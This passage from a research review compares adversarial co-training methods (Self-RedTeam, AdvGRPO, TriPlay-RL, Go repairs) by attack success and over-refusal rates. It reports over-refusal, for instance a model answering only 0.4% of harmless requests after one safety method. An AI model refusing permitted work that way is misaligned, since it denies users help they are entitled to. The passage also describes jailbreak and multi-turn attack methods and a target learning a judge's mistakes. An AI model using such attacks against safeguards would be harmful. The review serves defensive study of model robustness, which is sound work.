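Co-training protected the model much better than training on fixed attacks did. But when the training data included no conversations, co-training also made the model considerably worse at chat. Adding conversations restored the win rate but reduced the protection by ten points. Almost all of the harm to chat had therefore come from leaving conversations out. A developer who compared only the safety scores would have chosen the version trained without them, which is the wrong one for most uses.

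Over-refusal varied much more between models and methods. When Liu and colleagues co-trained a Llama model without letting it reason before answering, it answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. With reasoning and the conversation examples, it answered 93.6%. They also tried a rival safety method, LLM-LAT. It removed almost all harmful replies from the Llama model, but the model then answered only 0.4% of another set of harmless requests, down from 92.4%.

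Liu and colleagues did test the models with three existing attack methods from outside the training loop, all of which adapt to the target. Against Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of one fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and that of another from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third, which plans attacks over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%, and it still succeeded 80% of the time against the smaller 7B model. The co-trained prober had attacked in single messages, so the defense was weakest against the attack that differed most from training. The three methods are useful outside checks, but nobody had trained them against the finished models.

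Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their system, AdvGRPO, only on existing sets of attacks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against a 7B prober and, separately, a 14B one. Training reduced the share of disguised harmful requests that worked from 85.9% to 31.7% with the smaller prober and 21.2% with the larger. The larger prober also caused more over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.2% of suspicious-looking harmless requests before training, 95.6% after training with the smaller prober, and 88.8% after training with the larger.

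Retraining helped least against a collection of well-known jailbreaks that looked unlike the co-trained prober's attacks. The success rate of these jailbreaks fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because the prober had settled on a narrow set of approaches. They tried two ways of making its word choice less predictable, but neither produced a real variety of strategies.

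Their comparison with Self-RedTeam also shows how much over-refusal figures can vary. In their table, which uses a third team's measurements, the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B answers 82.8% of one set of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues themselves report 96.0% on what appears to be the same set. The teams may have used different versions of the method, so a small difference between two published systems probably means little.

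In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) also train the judge, which sorts the target's replies into three groups. The target receives −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful, so it scores higher by offering a safe alternative than by refusing. After ten rounds with Qwen3-14B, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one public benchmark and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another.

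The target's scores in reasoning, coding and instruction-following hardly changed. These tests can detect forgetting but not over-refusal, because few models would refuse a mathematics problem on safety grounds. The quality of the judge is also a concern for the smaller versions, because in a closed loop the target can learn the judge's mistakes. On a test set that Tan and colleagues built, the 14B judge was right 98.2% of the time after training, but the 4B judge was right only 56.2%.

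| Repaired target | Tests after the repair | New prober trained against the finished target |
|---|---|---|
| Robot runner, Gleave and colleagues | Old prober and ordinary blocker | Yes; won at least as often as the first |
| Go program after nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues | All earlier probers | Yes; won 81% at low search and 4% at higher search |
| GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues | GPT-Red, held-back attacks and saved human attacks | None reported |
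| Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues | Fixed attacks and three existing adaptive methods | None reported |
| AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed attacks | None reported |
| TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues | Fixed attacks | None reported |

The highest success rates for repair all come from systems that were not tested against a newly trained prober after the repair. The repairs in Go failed that test. The other repairs aren't necessarily worse than those in Go, but nobody has tested them this way.

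### Known attacks or a higher price

On a pessimistic reading, retraining only teaches the target to handle attacks it has already encountered. The Go results fit this reading well, since even nine rounds of retraining on loops didn't prepare the program for slightly different ones. Nasr and colleagues found similar evidence in language models when they broke a model trained to resist prompt injection by tuning their attacks to it.

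Retraining can work in some settings. Image classifiers trained on attacked images held up in tests by Uesato and colleagues, where the attacker could change each image only slightly and the developer could compute new attacks against the current classifier throughout training. Attacks on a Go program or a language model are not so tightly limited, so any training set is likely to leave out much of what an attacker could try.

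Others see repair as a way to make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found that their defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The fresh prober used 1,401 V100 days, less than 5% of the compute that went into the final target. The ninth prober used 26%, so it must have taken more than 7,000 V100 days. That is over three times what the original cyclic prober needed, and the ninth prober had a lower win rate. However, its total includes the eight earlier rounds, and a more direct attack might need less compute.

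Having the target search more positions also increases the compute needed to attack it. When the target searched four times as many positions, the fresh prober needed slightly more than four times as much compute to make the same progress, mainly because every practice game became slower. But the developer would have to run the extra search in every real game, while the attacker would have to train only once.

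How much it helps to make new attacks harder to find also depends on whether others can reuse them. A Go expert learned several of the new exploits and carried them out by hand against the repaired programs, without training an adversary. The developer of a hosted language model may be able to patch it against a new attack before the attack spreads. In a system where a single failure does serious harm, making attacks much harder to find may still not be enough.

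The developer also has to spend compute on finding attacks, because the target is repaired by training on them. In the nine-round experiment, training the probers took 18 times as much compute as repairing the target. Defending against an attack took little compute once the team had found it, so probers that are more varied and take less compute to train would probably improve these repairs more than extra training on the attacks they already had. Tseng and colleagues also suggest looking for targets that can learn the general idea from fewer examples, as people do with loops, or that can keep learning while an attacker is still searching.
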